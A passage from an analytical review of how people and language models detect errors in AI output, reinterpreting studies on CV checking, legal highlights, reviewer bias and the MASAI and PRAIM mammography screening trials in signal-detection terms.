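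Participants filled in NASA-TLX after every task, but the paper doesn't report the results, so it doesn't show whether those who caught silent defects worked harder or could have kept it up for a whole day. Everyone used the same interface, so the experiment measures how well people oversee an agent with one display and cannot show that any display raises throughput.

### Changing how the information looks

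In *MEET YOUR NEW COLLE(AI)GUE*, Braun, Greve and colleagues (2022) asked people to check data that an AI had supposedly extracted from job applicants' CVs and to mark each entry as correct or incorrect. The analysis covered 187 participants, mostly economics students, in eight groups of 21 to 25. The groups differed in whether the AI made many errors or few, whether the display used colour to link each entry to its place in the CV and show how certain the AI was, and whether it presented more or fewer entries at once.

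The researchers expected people to do better with the links and with fewer entries on screen, and worse with the more accurate AI. They report that the design significantly affected performance. A later article, *Humans supervising artificial intelligence* (Braun, Greve and colleagues, 2024), describes two online experiments on the same kind of task. One varied the information people received beforehand, and the other varied how the display presented information during the task. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors.

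These experiments suggest that layout and instructions matter when people check an AI's work. To draw conclusions about throughput from a significant effect, we would need to know whether d' changed or only c, and how long people took.

Studies that compare accurate and inaccurate AI also vary how common errors are. People might find a smaller share of an accurate AI's errors because those errors are subtler, or because they are rarer and people have come to require more evidence before flagging one. These explanations predict different false-alarm rates.

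Worledge and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and others in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI-generated highlights in the text cut the time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. The highlights may well have raised throughput, but ruling out a loss of quality would require an equivalence margin.

*BEYOND ACCURACY* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how presentation alone can affect a reviewer's criterion, though it tested language models and so provides no direct evidence about people. Five models judged whether a restaurant recommendation met a customer's requirements. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same, but the accompanying account of how another AI had reached the recommendation became longer and included more claims of checking. The models caught nearly every error with all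 versions. Their false-alarm rate rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most detailed one, and c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described greatly reduced the false alarms.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the criterion moved but sensitivity did not, because d' was 2.42 without an account and 2.68 with the longest one. This conclusion depends on very few judgements. The models missed about four of 285 errors without an account and none with the longest one, and when the hit rate is this close to one, a few misses change z(H) a great deal. If they had missed four in both cases, d' would have been about half a point lower with the longest account than without one. Vigilance researchers have the same problem when false alarm rates are near zero.

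### Fewer screen readings and more cancers found

The largest tests of AI-assisted review come from breast cancer screening. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram, and most mammograms show no cancer. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score, and the program marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

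Hernström and colleagues reported the screening results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues reported the interval cancers in *The Lancet* in 2026. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, so they serve as an estimate of the misses.

| | Double reading | AI-supported screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
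| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| False positives | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Screen readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false positives. This resembles the result for display C, since hits rose while the false-alarm rate stayed at about 1.5%. Calculated from each group's hit and false-alarm rates, d' was about 2.8 without AI and 3.0 with it.

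The result for interval cancers was less conclusive. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was the trial's goal, but did not establish a decrease.

They also understate the misses in the standard group. Randomly chosen groups of nearly equal size should contain about the same number of cancers, yet by the second report doctors had found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Some of the difference of 65 may be chance, but much of it is probably cancers that double reading missed and that had not yet caused symptoms. Some of those cancers would never have caused harm, so finding them early does not help every patient.

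The number of screen readings fell by 44%, and cancers found per 1,000 readings rose from 2.4 to 5.5. It is tempting to read this as a doubling of throughput, but a reading is not a unit of time. The readings that disappeared were second looks at low-risk mammograms, which are probably the quickest ones. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 mammograms are low-risk and take 30 seconds each, while the other 100 take 90 seconds:

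| | Readings | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 2,000 | 20 |
| Second reading only for high-risk mammograms | 1,100 | 12.5 |
| The same, with ten more seconds per low-risk mammogram | 1,100 | 15 |

The triage removes 45% of the readings but only 37.5% of the hours. If radiologists take a little longer over low-risk mammograms because nobody will read them again, the saving in hours falls to 25%. Follow-up adds more work, because radiologists discuss doubtful cases together and the women they recall need further tests. The AI group had 1,110 recalls and the standard group 1,027, so the AI group needed slightly more follow-up despite having fewer readings.

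The trial also does not show that the marks and scores made radiologists better at reading images. The reduction in readings comes almost entirely from the rule that most mammograms get one reader. A team could apply that rule without changing the screen.

The extra cancers might have come from triage as well. As in the highlighter example, knowing which mammograms are high-risk can raise hits without raising false positives overall, even if the radiologists' own discrimination stays the same. To isolate the effect of the display, the trial would have needed another group in which the program sorted the mammograms but radiologists saw no marks, or one in which radiologists saw the marks but two of them still read every mammogram.

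The German PRAIM study separates these elements a little better. Eisemann and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) analysed more than 460,000 screenings by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram whether or not they used AI, so the program did not reduce the number of readings. Its viewer tagged many mammograms as normal, and a "safety net" alerted radiologists who were about to pass a mammogram that the program had rated highly suspicious.

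Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, so the higher detection rate did not come from recalling more women. However, radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, so the mammograms were not randomly assigned. The researchers adjusted for differences between the two sets of mammograms, but differences they did not account for may have affected the results.

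The AI group included about 260,000 women, so one extra cancer per 1,000 means roughly 260 more cancers found. The safety net led to 204 diagnoses. The second radiologist would have caught some of those cancers anyway, but the comparison suggests that much of the gain came from giving radiologists a second opinion after they had judged the image. The team could offer this kind of second opinion with almost any display.
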